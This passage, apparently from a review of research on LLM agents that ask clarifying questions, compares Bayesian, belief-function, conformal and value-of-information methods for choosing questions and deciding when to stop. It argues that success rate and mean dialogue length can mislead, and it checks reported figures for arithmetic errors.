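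BED-LLM therefore uses probabilities to choose questions but still eliminates hypotheses after each answer. In the four-illness example, a yes to fever would remove only D, and A, B and C would each get a weight of one third. This is safer than dropping C as well, but the equal weights don't reflect that A is much more likely than C.

BED-LLM names a candidate when only one survives the check or when naming one is the most informative question. Otherwise it continues until it has asked twenty questions. It has no confidence threshold for stopping. The last surviving candidate may not be the answer, since the model may have failed to generate others.

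CA-BED, the agent of Arnould and colleagues, keeps a weight for every hypothesis and updates all the weights after each answer. It asks a language model to state a numerical probability for each answer under each hypothesis. It considers three questions at a time, simulates two steps ahead, and stops when one hypothesis has more than 80% of the weight or the question budget runs out.

Because the model's probabilities may be wrong and users sometimes answer inaccurately, CA-BED weakens the effect of every answer. The paper gives the adjusted probability as 0.7 times the model's probability plus 0.3. A hypothesis that an answer completely contradicts therefore keeps 30% of its weight relative to one that fits perfectly. In the four-illness example, a yes to fever would raise A to 36% instead of 45%.

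This caution adds turns. Suppose two equally likely candidates remain and one question separates them perfectly. An elimination agent stops after the answer. Under the printed formula, CA-BED reaches 77%, just short of its threshold, and has to ask again. It could never reach a threshold of 1.0, so the threshold has to suit the way the agent updates its weights.

CA-BED can also stop too early, because it assumes that answers are independent once the illness is known, but real symptoms often occur together. If the agent asked about fever and then about a high temperature, it would count the same fact twice. Without the weakening, the probability of A would rise from 45% to 54% although the agent had learned nothing new.

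The two research groups disagree about how to judge a simulated dialogue when several follow-up questions are possible after a simulated answer. Arnould and colleagues count only the best follow-up, arguing that the agent would never choose a worse one. Hu and colleagues compared this with averaging over all the follow-ups, using GPT-4, and averaging did better on four of five datasets and tied on the fifth. On a set of common objects, for example, the agent found 71.2% with averaging and 63.7% when counting only the best. Counting only the best seems sound in principle if the simulated scores are accurate. If they are noisy, the highest score is often an overestimate, which may be why averaging worked better.

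CA-BED can also ask multiple-choice questions, whose answers can carry more than one bit of information. In Twenty Questions, this shortened the average dialogue from 12.8 turns to 8.8 and raised the success rate from 82.9% to 89.2%. But in a set of murder mysteries, the success rate fell from 46% to 38%, apparently because the model wrote overlapping options.

### Belief in a set of hypotheses

Both Bayesian agents have to give each hypothesis its own weight, even when the evidence doesn't justify a specific weight. For example, a medical text may say that a fever "may indicate" A or B without giving a reason to prefer either. If the agent splits the weight evenly, it appears to have evidence that A and B are equally likely.

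*INFOGATHERER* avoids this with Dempster–Shafer theory, which can assign belief to a set of hypotheses. The amount of belief assigned to a set is its mass, and the masses add up to 1. For example, the agent could put a mass of 0.7 on "A or B" and 0.3 on "any of the four", where the 0.3 represents what it doesn't know.

Before the dialogue starts, the agent builds a network from reference documents, with hypotheses at the top, conditions that connect them to symptoms in the middle, and facts the user can report at the bottom. A language model reads passages about each link and turns them into masses. The test of whether the agent can recover a network from text used synthetic texts based on a known network from an existing dataset, with varied wording and added irrelevant details. On average, 91% of the links the agent drew were correct, and it found 88% of the true links.

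To combine two pieces of evidence, the agent multiplies their masses and assigns each product to the hypotheses that both pieces allow. In the example, suppose a second answer puts 0.6 on A alone and 0.4 on "any of the four". The combined masses are 0.60 on A, 0.28 on "A or B" and 0.12 on "any of the four".

If the second answer had instead put the 0.6 on C, it would have contradicted the 0.7 on "A or B". The agent would then assign their product, 0.42, to "any of the four". A contradiction therefore makes the agent less sure, and the dialogue lasts longer than it would if the agent ignored the conflict.

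To decide when to stop, the agent converts masses into ordinary probabilities by dividing the mass on each set equally among its members. In the case without a contradiction, A gets 0.60 plus half of 0.28 plus a quarter of 0.12, which adds up to 0.77. The agent needs 0.85 to stop, so it asks another question. After the contradiction, C would lead with only 0.32. If no hypothesis reaches 0.85 after 15 turns, the agent abstains.

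The agent chooses questions by looking at two kinds of uncertainty: how much mass rests on large sets, and how much the remaining sets compete with each other. It first asks questions that should break up the large sets. Once little mass remains on them, it asks questions that separate the leading hypotheses. Unlike Uncertainty of Thoughts, it doesn't simulate several questions ahead.

The distinction is useful for choosing questions, but the stopping rule doesn't use it. An agent that knows nothing puts all its mass on "any of the four" illnesses. Another agent might have strong evidence for each illness and put a mass of 0.25 on each. After the conversion, both have 25% confidence in every illness, even though only the second has any evidence.

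It is also unclear whether a confidence of 0.85 means that the agent is right 85% of the time. The researchers chose the threshold from experience, and the success rates of 64% to 69% count both abstentions and wrong answers as failures. The success rate among only the answers the agent gave would be a better check.

### Counting the candidates that remain plausible

All of these agents get their probabilities from a language model, and those probabilities can be badly wrong. In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, play Twenty Questions and calculated its uncertainty from its output probabilities. The measured uncertainty stayed about the same throughout the game, although each answer should have reduced it.

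Their alternative is to count how many candidates remain plausible, using a cut-off based on cases with known answers:

1. Collect some example dialogues and record the probability that the model gives to the right answer in each.
2. Set the cut-off so that the right answer is above it in, say, 90% of the examples.
3. In a new dialogue, keep every candidate above the cut-off. These candidates form the prediction set.
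4. For each question the agent could ask, estimate how large the prediction set would be after the answer, and ask the question with the smallest average.

In the four-illness example, a cut-off of 0.08 would keep A, B and C after a yes to fever and drop D. The method corrects for overconfidence because a model that often gives the right answer a low probability gets a lower cut-off, which keeps more candidates in the set.

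Ideally, the agent would stop once any next question would leave one candidate on average. Since it may never reach that point, Chan and colleagues have it stop when the standard deviation of the uncertainty estimates falls below a small threshold. The estimates have settled by then, but several candidates could still remain.

The method was tested on twenty animals, and the test was repeated five times. The comparisons include Uncertainty of Thoughts and a version that picks questions the same way but uses the model's own probabilities.

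| Method | Replies | Mean turns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | yes/no | 13.6 | 57% |
| Model's own probabilities | yes/no | 11.4 | 31% |
| Prediction sets | yes/no | 11.9 | 37% |
| Model's own probabilities | free text | 10.0 | 65% |
| Prediction sets | free text | 10.6 | 83% |

With yes/no replies, prediction sets made little difference, since the six-point gap is well within the variation between runs. Uncertainty of Thoughts did better on these, probably because it looks several questions ahead. The improvement was larger with free-text replies, though the result for the model's own probabilities varied widely (standard deviation 18 points). None of the methods was efficient, since repeatedly halving a set of twenty candidates finds the answer in only 4.4 questions on average.

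The 90% figure also applies only on average, over randomly generated dialogues of a given length. The agent picks its questions deliberately, so in practice the right answer may be in the set more or less often than that. Another limitation is that the method needs enough examples. There were only 36 for neurology questions, and the sets contained the right answer less often than intended.

### Whether another question is worth its price

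An agent with a confidence threshold stops asking when it is sure enough, but this rule doesn't account for whether another question would help. If the user can't supply the missing fact, an agent with a threshold of 0.85 may keep asking until it reaches its question limit. Under a rule from decision theory, the agent asks a question only if the expected benefit, called the value of information, is greater than the burden of asking.

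To calculate it, we put the benefit of a question and the penalty for asking it on the same scale. Say a right diagnosis is worth 100 points and a wrong one nothing. At the start of the four-illness example, any diagnosis has a 25% chance of being right. After the fever question, the most likely illness has a 45% chance, whether the patient says yes or no. The question therefore raises the expected score by 20 points, and the agent should ask it if the penalty is smaller than that.

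This measure differs from information gain. Asking about headaches first would gain 0.53 bits, compared with 0.40 for fever, but either question would raise the chance of a right answer to 45%, so their immediate value is the same. The extra information from asking about headaches helps only if the agent then asks another question.

After a yes to both questions, A has a 75% chance of being right. Asking about the rash would raise the expected chance of a right answer to 82.5%, a gain of 7.5 points. The agent should ask if the penalty for a question is 5 points, but answer A now if the penalty is 10, even though an agent with a threshold of 0.8 would keep asking.

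Looking only one question ahead can make the agent stop too soon. If each question deducts 22 points, the fever question isn't worth asking by itself, so the agent would answer immediately and be right a quarter of the time. But asking about both fever and headaches raises the chance of a right answer from 25% to 76.5%, a gain of 51.5 points for a deduction of 44. Simulating several questions can therefore help the agent decide when to stop, just as it helps the agent choose a question.

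*Stop or Clarify?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2027) applies a cost rule to fact-checking. Its agent reads a claim and some evidence, then decides whether to give a verdict or "clarify" by searching for more documents. The agent never questions a person, but the decision to stop has the same form.

The agent adds the estimated risk of stopping now to the estimated benefit of another search, then subtracts a penalty for searching. It continues only if the result is above a threshold. The risk depends on factors such as how certain the verdict is, how well the evidence covers the claim and whether the passages conflict. The agent estimates the benefit from earlier searches in similar situations.

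The agent measures how useful an earlier search was by adding the drop in risk to the improvement in evidence, then subtracting a penalty for the search. It doesn't need to know whether the verdict was right, so the method is practical outside a test. But a search can make the evidence look better and still lead to a wrong verdict. The agent also learns only from searches it carried out, so it has no record of what another search would have found in the cases where it stopped.

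The formula differs from a true value of information in two ways. It subtracts the cost twice, once when recording the benefit of an earlier search and again when making the decision. It also adds the risk of stopping to the expected benefit, so a very doubtful claim can trigger another search even if similar searches have never helped. Dong and colleagues want to avoid wasting searches on such claims, and whether the formula does so depends on the threshold they choose.

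On average, the method was more accurate than the fact-checking and search methods used for comparison, although the improvement on 300 scientific claims was inconclusive. The agent could search at most twice for each of those claims and once for each item in the other two datasets. These limits make the experiments a weak test of whether the rule would end a long dialogue at the right time.

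## Why success rate alone misleads

*INFOGATHERER* doesn't test its claim that an agent could succeed nearly 100% of the time by asking an unlimited number of questions. All of its agents had at most 15 turns, and within that limit, longer dialogues did not always come with higher success. On the medical cases with GPT-5 nano, the agent that decides for itself when to answer was right 41.6% of the time after 2.1 turns, while MediQ, which waits for a high confidence rating, was right 59.1% of the time after 10.7 turns. But the paper's own agent did better than MediQ in fewer turns, reaching 69.3% in 7.4. On the legal cases, MediQ took 9.4 turns and was right only 27.2% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing at random.

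Whether unlimited questions would bring success close to 100% depends on the rules of the test. If the agent gets one final answer, asking can at most reveal all the hidden facts, so its success rate is capped at the rate it reaches with full information, which was 71.5% for the best model in InteractComp. If the user confirms correct guesses and the agent may keep guessing, its success rate would approach 100%.

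### Naming every candidate

Arnould and colleagues use a version of Twenty Questions with 111 possible targets. Suppose that all are equally likely, the user always answers correctly, and an agent names the targets one at a time ("Is it a zebra?"). With a budget of 20 turns, it names the right one in 20 of 111 cases, or 18%. Each further turn adds 0.9 percentage points to its success rate. With 110 turns, the agent always succeeds, because 110 noes leave one candidate.

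| Agent | Question budget | Success rate | Mean dialogue length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 20 | 18% | 18.3 |
| One by one | 55 | 50% | 41.6 |
| One by one | 110 | 100% | 56.0 |
| Halving | 7 or more | 100% | 6.85 |

The first three rows show the same agent, which asks equally poor questions in each. Its success rate rises from 18% to 100% only because the test allows more turns. It then matches the halving agent's success rate, although it needs about eight times as many questions.

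A question budget limits this kind of inflation when there are many candidates, but does little when there are few, as in the test with five diseases and five turns.

Listing candidates also works only if the user can recognise the right answer, and a patient usually can't. InteractComp's prompt instructs agents not to ask the user to confirm a complete answer or a candidate's name. An agent that asked anyway would usually gain nothing, because the simulated user sees a description of the target without its name and would have to reply "I don't know".

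### Asking the same question again

An agent can also raise its success rate by repeating questions if the user sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose each reply is right 80% of the time, mistakes are independent, and the agent asks every question three times and takes the majority answer. The majority is right if all three replies are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which adds up to 89.6%.

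The effect on a whole dialogue is larger, because an agent that finds one of eight candidates by halving needs the right answer to three questions in a row.

| Times each question is asked | Majority is right | All three majorities are right | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 51.2% | 3 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 71.9% | 9 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 83.6% | 15 |
| 7 | 96.7% | 90.3% | 21 |

The success rate rises from 51% to 90% with the same three questions. The agent could save some turns by stopping once further replies can't change the majority. If it asks each question up to three times, for example, it needs the third reply only when the first two disagree, so it averages 2.32 turns per question.

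If the user repeats the same mistake every time, the accuracy of the majority answer stays at 80% and the success rate at 51.2%, however often the agent asks. Mixed cases fall in between. For example, if the user is consistently wrong about one fact in ten and otherwise makes only random slips, repeating the questions can bring the majority answer's accuracy close to 90% but no higher.

Simulated users probably repeat many of their mistakes. Deng and colleagues asked their simulated user the same questions three times and found its behaviour stable, so asking again would seldom have changed a wrong reply. Mistakes may also be much rarer than in the example. Gao and colleagues compared 795 replies from their simulated user with human labels and found that 94.0% matched and only 1.1% had yes and no reversed.

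Repeating questions can correct mistaken answers, but it uses more questions than necessary. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi studied guessing games with wrong answers in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam later asked how many yes/no questions it takes to find one of a million objects if one answer may be a lie. Twenty questions are enough when every answer is true. Asking each of them twice, and once more after a disagreement, takes up to 41 questions, but 25 are enough if they are chosen so that their answers can be checked against one another.

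### One agent with two stopping thresholds

The calculations so far use hypothetical agents. Arnould and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of dialogue length in a real one. They took Uncertainty of Thoughts and softened its updates, as in CA-BED, so that it no longer eliminated candidates outright. They then ran it with two stopping thresholds, without changing how it chose questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 played both the agent and the user.

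The thresholds were 0.8 and 1.0. With softened updates, the agent almost never reaches 1.0, so at that threshold it kept asking until it used up its budget of 10 turns for the murder mysteries and 20 for Twenty Questions.

| Test | Threshold | Success rate (95% interval) | Mean dialogue length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective cases | 0.8 | 33.0% (24.6–42.7) | 5.3 |
| Detective cases | 1.0 | 41.0% (31.9–50.8) | 10.0 |
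| Twenty Questions | 0.8 | 90.1% (83.1–94.4) | 12.8 |
| Twenty Questions | 1.0 | 89.2% (82.0–93.7) | 19.8 |

On the detective cases, the second agent solved 41 of 100 mysteries and the first solved 33, but the second asked nearly twice as many questions. The eight-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the extra questions may have helped a lot or not at all. A reader who saw only the success rates could easily conclude that the second agent asks better questions, when both choose them in the same way.

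In Twenty Questions, seven extra turns per game made no visible difference to the success rate. The two rates correspond to 100 and 99 successes in 111 games. The agent had apparently learned all it would by the time one candidate had 80% of the weight.

Short dialogues can also be misleading. The unsoftened version of the method averaged 7.2 turns in Twenty Questions, close to the minimum of 6.85, but found only 60.4% of the targets. It halved the candidates efficiently but often eliminated the right one. More turns alone would not have helped, because the method has nothing left to ask about once a single candidate remains.

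### Forcing agents to ask more

Deng and colleagues tested the effect of extra questions in two ways, both on a sample of 50 InteractComp cases. In one, they raised the maximum number of rounds from 5 to 10 and then 20, and let the agent decide how to use them. A round is a single action, such as a question or a web search. GPT-5 used few of the extra rounds to ask questions. It averaged 1.1 questions per case with a limit of 5 rounds, 1.8 with 10 and 1.9 with 20, while its success rate rose from 14% to 16% and then 20%.

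In the other experiment, the agent had to ask a minimum number of questions, between 2 and 10, before it could answer. With a minimum of eight, GPT-5 asked 9.4 questions on average and got 40% of the cases right.

The paper describes this result in one place as a rise from 14% to 40% and in another as a doubling from 20% to 40%. Without a minimum, GPT-5 scored 14% with 5 rounds and 20% with 20 rounds. The 20% is the fairer starting point because those runs allowed the most rounds. The paper lists a limit of 10 rounds for the forced runs, but one of them averaged 11.6 questions, so the real limit must have been higher.

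In a sample of 50, these percentages are 7, 10 and 20 cases. The three-case difference between the two starting figures could easily be chance. The ten extra cases under forced questioning are harder to attribute to chance, especially since the two highest minimums both gave 40%. The size of the gain is still uncertain, and GPT-5 scored only 20% in one forced run with 6.1 questions.

The other three models gained less or nothing. The table compares the 20-round runs that had no minimum to the forced run in which each model asked the most questions.

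| Model | Questions, free | Success, free | Questions, forced | Success, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.9 | 20% | 11.6 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.5 | 10% | 12.6 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8 | 8% | 10.5 | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 8% | 16.5 | 4% |

A comparison on success rate alone could therefore rank either model first. DeepSeek-V3.1 scores higher than GPT-5 when only DeepSeek-V3.1 is forced to ask questions, but GPT-5 scores much higher when both are.

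Some models may have gained more than others because they fail in different ways. Deng and colleagues sorted the failures from their main test and found that 70.5% of GPT-5's came from answering after little or no questioning. In 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, the model asked questions and searched but still chose the wrong candidate. Requiring a minimum number of questions prevents hasty answers, but it doesn't help an agent that asks about the wrong things or misreads the replies.

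Newer models can also stop too early. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026, on incomplete requests to a database. For example, a user might ask the agent to "rank the products" without saying what to rank them by. The agent can inspect the database and question a simulated user before it writes the query. The researchers kept only the 171 tasks that the agent had solved when it got all the clarifications in advance, so it should be able to solve close to 100% of them if it asks the right questions.

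The agent got 64.9% of the tasks right when told to ask two questions and 88.9% when told to ask ten. This result is the best support here for the claim in *INFOGATHERER*. When the success rate ceiling is near 100% and the user has most of the answers, asking many questions can bring an agent most of the way to that ceiling.

But many of those questions were unnecessary. When told to ask ten, the agent asked 9.5 on average. Of these, 4.8 were about something the request had left open, 2.9 were about details that didn't matter, and 1.8 were questions the user couldn't answer. The paper's own method has the agent write down its planned questions and forbids it to submit a query until it has asked or deliberately dropped each one. With this method, the agent reached a success rate of 81.3% with 4.2 questions. Forcing ten questions therefore raised the success rate by 7.6 points but more than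 doubled the number of questions. A reader who saw only the success rates would prefer the forced agent without knowing about the extra questions.

The agent also did better when it could decide for itself when to stop asking. It then asked 2.3 questions on average and got 74.3% right, nearly ten percentage points more than when it had to ask two every time. Presumably it asked more questions on the tasks that needed them.

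When Li and colleagues told the agent to list its questions first, it planned 4.1 on average but asked only 3.3. It often became confident after a few replies, or after finding something in the database, and skipped the rest. It stopped even earlier when shown the whole database at the start, asking 2.0 questions and getting 69.6% right. As with web search in InteractComp, the extra material may have raised the agent's confidence without revealing what the user wanted.

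### Diminishing returns

The first few questions usually help the most. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measured this for eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok-4.6, on customer service and shopping tasks. With no limit on questions, the agents averaged 49.4 points out of 100. A limit of one question lowered the average by 7.1 points, a limit of two by 4.0, and a limit of three by 2.8.

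These losses look small because the agents scored about 35 points without asking anything, and asking questions added only about 14 more. Limits of one, two and three questions kept 49%, 71% and 80% of that gain. Allowing one question added about 7 points, a second about 3, and a third just over 1. All questions beyond the third together added less than 3.

The averages hide large differences between models. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over not asking, or about 1 point per question. GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points, or about 20 per question. Across the eight models, how often a model asked didn't predict how much it gained from asking.

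Later questions can bring small returns even when there is more to learn. In the shopping tasks, the user held back 7.1 requirements on average, such as a package size or a price limit. Even with no limit on questions, the agents discovered only 31.1% of them.

In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026), a study of programming assistants, accuracy rose more when the average budget went from 0.5 to 0.75 questions per problem than when it went from 0.75 to 1.0, and didn't rise beyond that. This plateau is only weak evidence that further questions don't help, because the training method enforced the larger budgets loosely or not at all. One group of trained models asked fewer questions than the untrained model (about 0.72 to 0.78 per problem, compared with 0.86) and wrote correct programs more often.

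More questions can reduce the success rate. On airline and retail tasks, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found that success rose from about 15% without questions to over 21% with a moderate question budget, then fell as the budget grew further. The paper attributes the fall to redundant exchanges that distract the agent. Real agents have to reread the whole dialogue before they answer, and irrelevant material can mislead them. An extra question could never lower the expected success rate of an ideal agent, because it would ignore a useless reply.

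How quickly the returns diminish should also depend on how much is missing. Huang and colleagues built logic puzzles in which the agent needs a known number of missing facts. They counted an attempt as a success if the facts the agent gathered were enough to determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gave. Across models, the correlation between the number of turns and success was 0.19 when one fact was missing and 0.66 in the puzzles with the most missing facts. The models tended to underestimate how many facts they needed. When two were missing, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high.

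The correlation doesn't prove that the extra turns caused the success, since better models may simply keep asking questions longer. But in experiments that varied the number of turns directly, using the logic puzzles and a set of gene regulation problems, more turns generally left the models with more of the facts they needed.

### Facts the user doesn't have

Asking more questions can't produce a fact that the user doesn't know. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem with bug reports for real software. They removed details from each report and had a language model ask all its clarifying questions at once. GPT-5 played the user, with access to the original report. A separate agent then received the replies and tried to fix the bug. It succeeded if its fix passed the software's tests.

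| Who asks | Questions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent gets the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI is a small model trained to ask relevant questions that users can answer. Its lead over GPT-5 is three bugs out of 250, so the two are practically tied on success. But CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions, which the success rate doesn't show.

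When models asked more questions, the success rate levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. A user can usually copy an error message or look up a version number, but probably can't say in what order the program's internal components run. Even for GPT-5 and CLARITI, only about 37% of questions were answerable.

That share may be too low for real users, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable only if the original report contained the answer. Someone who had just run into the bug could often answer other questions by running a command and reporting the result. Some users, though, might not understand the question.

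The researchers also argue that unanswerable questions do active harm. When they left answerability out of CLARITI's training, its success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and GPT-5 nano had a 29.6% success rate with almost the same share. The questions probably changed in some other way too, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the unanswerable ones did.

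If the user lacks the missing fact, the best an agent can do is notice this and stop asking. In one case, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked none. Success rate alone doesn't measure whether an agent avoids such questions.

### Questions that don't separate the candidates

The user may know the answer to a question and still not help the agent much. In Gao and colleagues' game of guessing a paper's main idea, the answers to 100 questions could provide up to 158 bits of information. But an answer the agent can already predict provides none, so the dialogue can get longer without the agent learning more.

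Something close to this happened in their experiments. The first ten questions raised the score of the model's guess, on a scale from 1 to 10, by 1.3 to 3.2 points, depending on the model. The next twenty raised it by only 0.2 to 0.8. Over the last 70 questions, three of the six models gained almost nothing, two improved slowly, and only GPT-5.4 kept improving steadily.

The researchers then checked whether a long dialogue can make up for a bad start. For four of the models, they took the best and the worst game on each paper, cut both off after 30 questions, and had the same model continue each three times. After 100 questions, the better start was still ahead on 73% to 79% of the papers.

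Better questions raised scores, although asking more questions had not. In another experiment, four models each proposed a question in every round, and one of them chose which to ask. After 30 rounds, the score was between 5.19 and 5.34 no matter which model chose. The weaker models scored over a point higher this way than when they used only their own questions, so they could recognise a good question but often couldn't come up with one.

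Huang and colleagues found a similar slowdown in Twenty Questions. The models ruled out many candidates early, but their later questions often failed to separate the closely related ones that remained. Thinking of a question that tells two similar animals apart is harder than asking whether something is an animal.

GPT-4o-mini's results in InteractComp also fit this explanation. On 50 cases, GPT-4o-mini asked 269 questions and GPT-5 asked 113. Deng and colleagues rated 21.5% of GPT-4o-mini's questions as useful, compared with 38.1% of GPT-5's, and its answers improved only about a fifth as much as GPT-5's after asking. Forcing GPT-4o-mini to ask more would mostly have added useless questions.

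People can outperform language models with shorter dialogues. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 turns per case. The physicians made the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%, and the physicians used 40% fewer turns. But a short dialogue does not always indicate skill, since the model that asked the fewest questions stopped after five turns and was right in only 25% of cases.

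### Answers the agent doesn't use

An agent can also get the information it needs and still answer wrongly. To separate asking from answering, Huang and colleagues gave several models the same completed Twenty Questions dialogue and had each name the target. The stronger models were right more often. On a set of clinical decision problems, models that asked questions in the wrong order were less accurate even when they ended up with every fact they needed.

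Arnould and colleagues ran a similar check by giving finished dialogues to a separate reasoning model. In Twenty Questions, the agent that used ordinary prompting found 57.7% of the targets, while the reasoning model identified 94.6% from the same dialogues. In more than a third of the games, the agent seems to have had enough information and failed to use it. The reasoning model's task was somewhat easier, because ordinary prompting produces many direct guesses, and a confirmed guess reveals the answer. The gap was much smaller for CA-BED, the agent that updates probabilities. It found 82.9% of the targets, and the reasoning model identified 85.6%.

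The same check can help decide whether to raise a question budget. It needs only the saved dialogues and a second model. If the second model finds many more of the right answers than the agent did, the agent's main problem is how it uses the replies, and a larger budget will probably make the dialogues longer without fixing that problem.

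## Counting the length of a dialogue

Dialogue length is commonly averaged over either the games won or all games, and the two averages can rank the same two agents in opposite order. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 guess objects from a collection of 1,854 without seeing the list. The games it won took 12.6 turns on average with ordinary prompting and 14.9 with their planning method. Over all games, ordinary prompting was slightly slower, at 18.8 turns against 18.6. The average over games won leaves out the losses, and GPT-4 lost more often with ordinary prompting.

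### Three formulas and an identity

Suppose a test has T dialogues and S of them succeed. Let R be the number of turns in all the dialogues together, and Rₛ the number in the successful ones. Hu and colleagues define three measures:

- success rate = S / T
- mean dialogue length = R / T
- mean successful length = Rₛ / S

We can add the mean failed length, which is (R − Rₛ) / (T − S). Every turn belongs to either a successful dialogue or a failed one, so the four figures have to fit together:

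mean dialogue length = success rate × mean successful length + failure rate × mean failed length.

This follows from splitting R into Rₛ and R − Rₛ and dividing both parts by T. The first part, Rₛ / T, equals S / T times Rₛ / S, and the second part factors the same way using the number of failures, T − S. For example, if six of ten dialogues succeed in a total of 30 turns and the other four fail in a total of 60, the mean successful length is 5 and the mean failed length is 15. The mean dialogue length is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9, which equals 90 turns divided by ten dialogues.

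In the tests run by Hu and colleagues, a dialogue ends only with the right answer or at the last turn, so the mean length of failed dialogues should equal the question budget. The table applies the identity to some of their 2024 GPT-4 results, only to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Task and budget | Method | Success rate | Mean successful length | Mean length, calculated | Mean length, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
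| Common objects, 20 turns | Ordinary prompting | 50.5% | 13.1 | 16.52 | 16.5 |
| Common objects, 20 turns | Planning | 71.2% | 10.8 | 13.45 | 13.5 |
| Troubleshooting, 20 turns | Ordinary prompting | 43.7% | 13.4 | 17.12 | 17.1 |
| Troubleshooting, 20 turns | Planning | 67.3% | 7.8 | 11.79 | 11.8 |
| Five diseases, 5 turns | Planning | 97.0% | 2.0 | 2.09 | 2.1 |
| Five diseases, list hidden, 5 turns | Ordinary prompting | 44.2% | 3.5 | 4.34 | 4.9 |

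In the second row, for instance, the calculation is 0.712 × 10.8 + 0.288 × 20. The calculated and reported figures agree to within rounding in every row except the last. When every failure runs to the budget, the mean dialogue length therefore adds no information, since it can be calculated from the success rate, the mean length of successful dialogues and the budget.

It also means the mean length partly measures success. On common objects, planning shortened the average game by about 3 turns. If GPT-4 had won 71.2% of its games but still needed 13.1 turns for each win, the mean would have fallen from 16.5 to 15.1. Almost half of the reduction therefore came from winning more often, and the rest from winning faster.

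The budget also affects the mean. A lost game counts as 20 turns only because the game stops there. If the budget were 40 turns and the agent still lost the same games, its mean length would rise from 13.5 to 19.2.

### Using the identity to find errors

The last row of the table can't be right. With a success rate of 44.2%, a mean successful length of 3.5 and a limit of 5 turns, the mean dialogue length is at most 4.3, or 4.4 allowing for rounding. The reported mean of 4.9 would require the failed dialogues to average 6 turns, one more than the limit.

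The identity shows that at least one figure is wrong, but not which. The success rate is possible, because 46 of the 104 dialogues is 44.2%. A misprint for 4.3 seems the simplest explanation, but the mean length of successful dialogues could be wrong instead. The same paper has a smaller discrepancy in troubleshooting with the list hidden, where the planning method's reported mean is 16.8 turns but the other figures allow at most 16.5.

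A similar check works on the share of dialogues that reach the question limit. In AMIGO, the dress-guessing test, Wang and Mahjoubfar report that Qwen3.5-397B used all 20 questions without answering in 54.8% of dialogues with the smallest galleries. Those dialogues alone contribute 0.548 × 20 = 10.96 turns to the mean. The reported mean is 11.07, which leaves only 0.11 turns for all the other dialogues. But the 10.2% of dialogues in which the model answered correctly took at least 6.5 turns on average, which adds at least 0.66 turns, so the mean should be at least 11.6. One of the figures must be wrong, or the two tables measure different things.

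### Why weak agents win quickly

Unlike the agents in the tests by Hu and colleagues, those in the Twenty Questions games run by Arnould and colleagues can end a game early with a wrong answer. Arnould and colleagues report both averages for GPT-5.4-nano, so we can use the identity to calculate the mean length of its failed games.

| Method | Success rate | Mean successful length | Mean failed length | Mean dialogue length |
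|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 28.8% | 6.8 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| CA-BED | 82.0% | 12.6 | 19.8 | 13.9 |

Mean successful length leaves out failed dialogues, however long they were. Ordinary prompting found only 32 of the 111 targets, probably the easy ones, and its mean matches the 6.85 turns that perfect halving needs on average over all 111. CA-BED's mean is almost twice as long, but it found 91 targets, including many that took more turns, and each of those longer successes raised its average.

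We can see the effect most clearly by returning to the agent that names 111 targets one by one.

| Question budget | Success rate | Mean successful length | Mean dialogue length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5% | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 18% | 10.5 | 18.3 |
| 110 | 100% | 56.0 | 56.0 |

With a budget of five turns, its wins take 3 turns on average, less than half as many as perfect halving takes. A tighter budget makes the average length of successful dialogues look better because it excludes the slow wins.

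Someone who has the individual dialogues can avoid this bias by averaging only over the cases that both agents solved. That comparison is fair, but it leaves out the harder cases that only one of them solved.

### What counts as a turn

A dialogue's length also depends on what researchers count as a turn, including whether they count the final answer. In the sample games printed by Hu and colleagues, the final guess, "Is X a snow leopard?", counts as a turn. AMIGO counts only the turns before the final guess. The difference is at most one turn, which matters little in a game of 15 turns but a lot in a short one. With the planning method, Llama 3 70B diagnosed 90.4% of the patients in the five-disease test, and its successful dialogues had a mean length of 1.0. The model asked almost no questions in those dialogues if the diagnosis counts as a turn, and about one per dialogue if it doesn't.

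The final answer can also count as a turn. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the last allowed turn has to be a final answer, so a limit of five turns leaves room for four questions. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) defines a turn as one user message followed by one model reply, so an agent that answers immediately has taken one turn, and an agent that asks one question first has taken two.

Invalid questions can change the count much more. AMIGO counts them as turns, and they account for most of the gap between two models in its largest galleries, where Gemma4-12B averaged 17.7 turns and Gemma4-31B averaged 8.5. The rules blocked 54% of the smaller model's questions and 13% of the larger one's, which leaves roughly eight valid questions for the first and seven for the second. In *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025), the agent rewrites an invalid question before the simulated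 user sees it, so a violation doesn't add a turn. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but reporting valid and invalid questions separately makes the lengths easier to compare.

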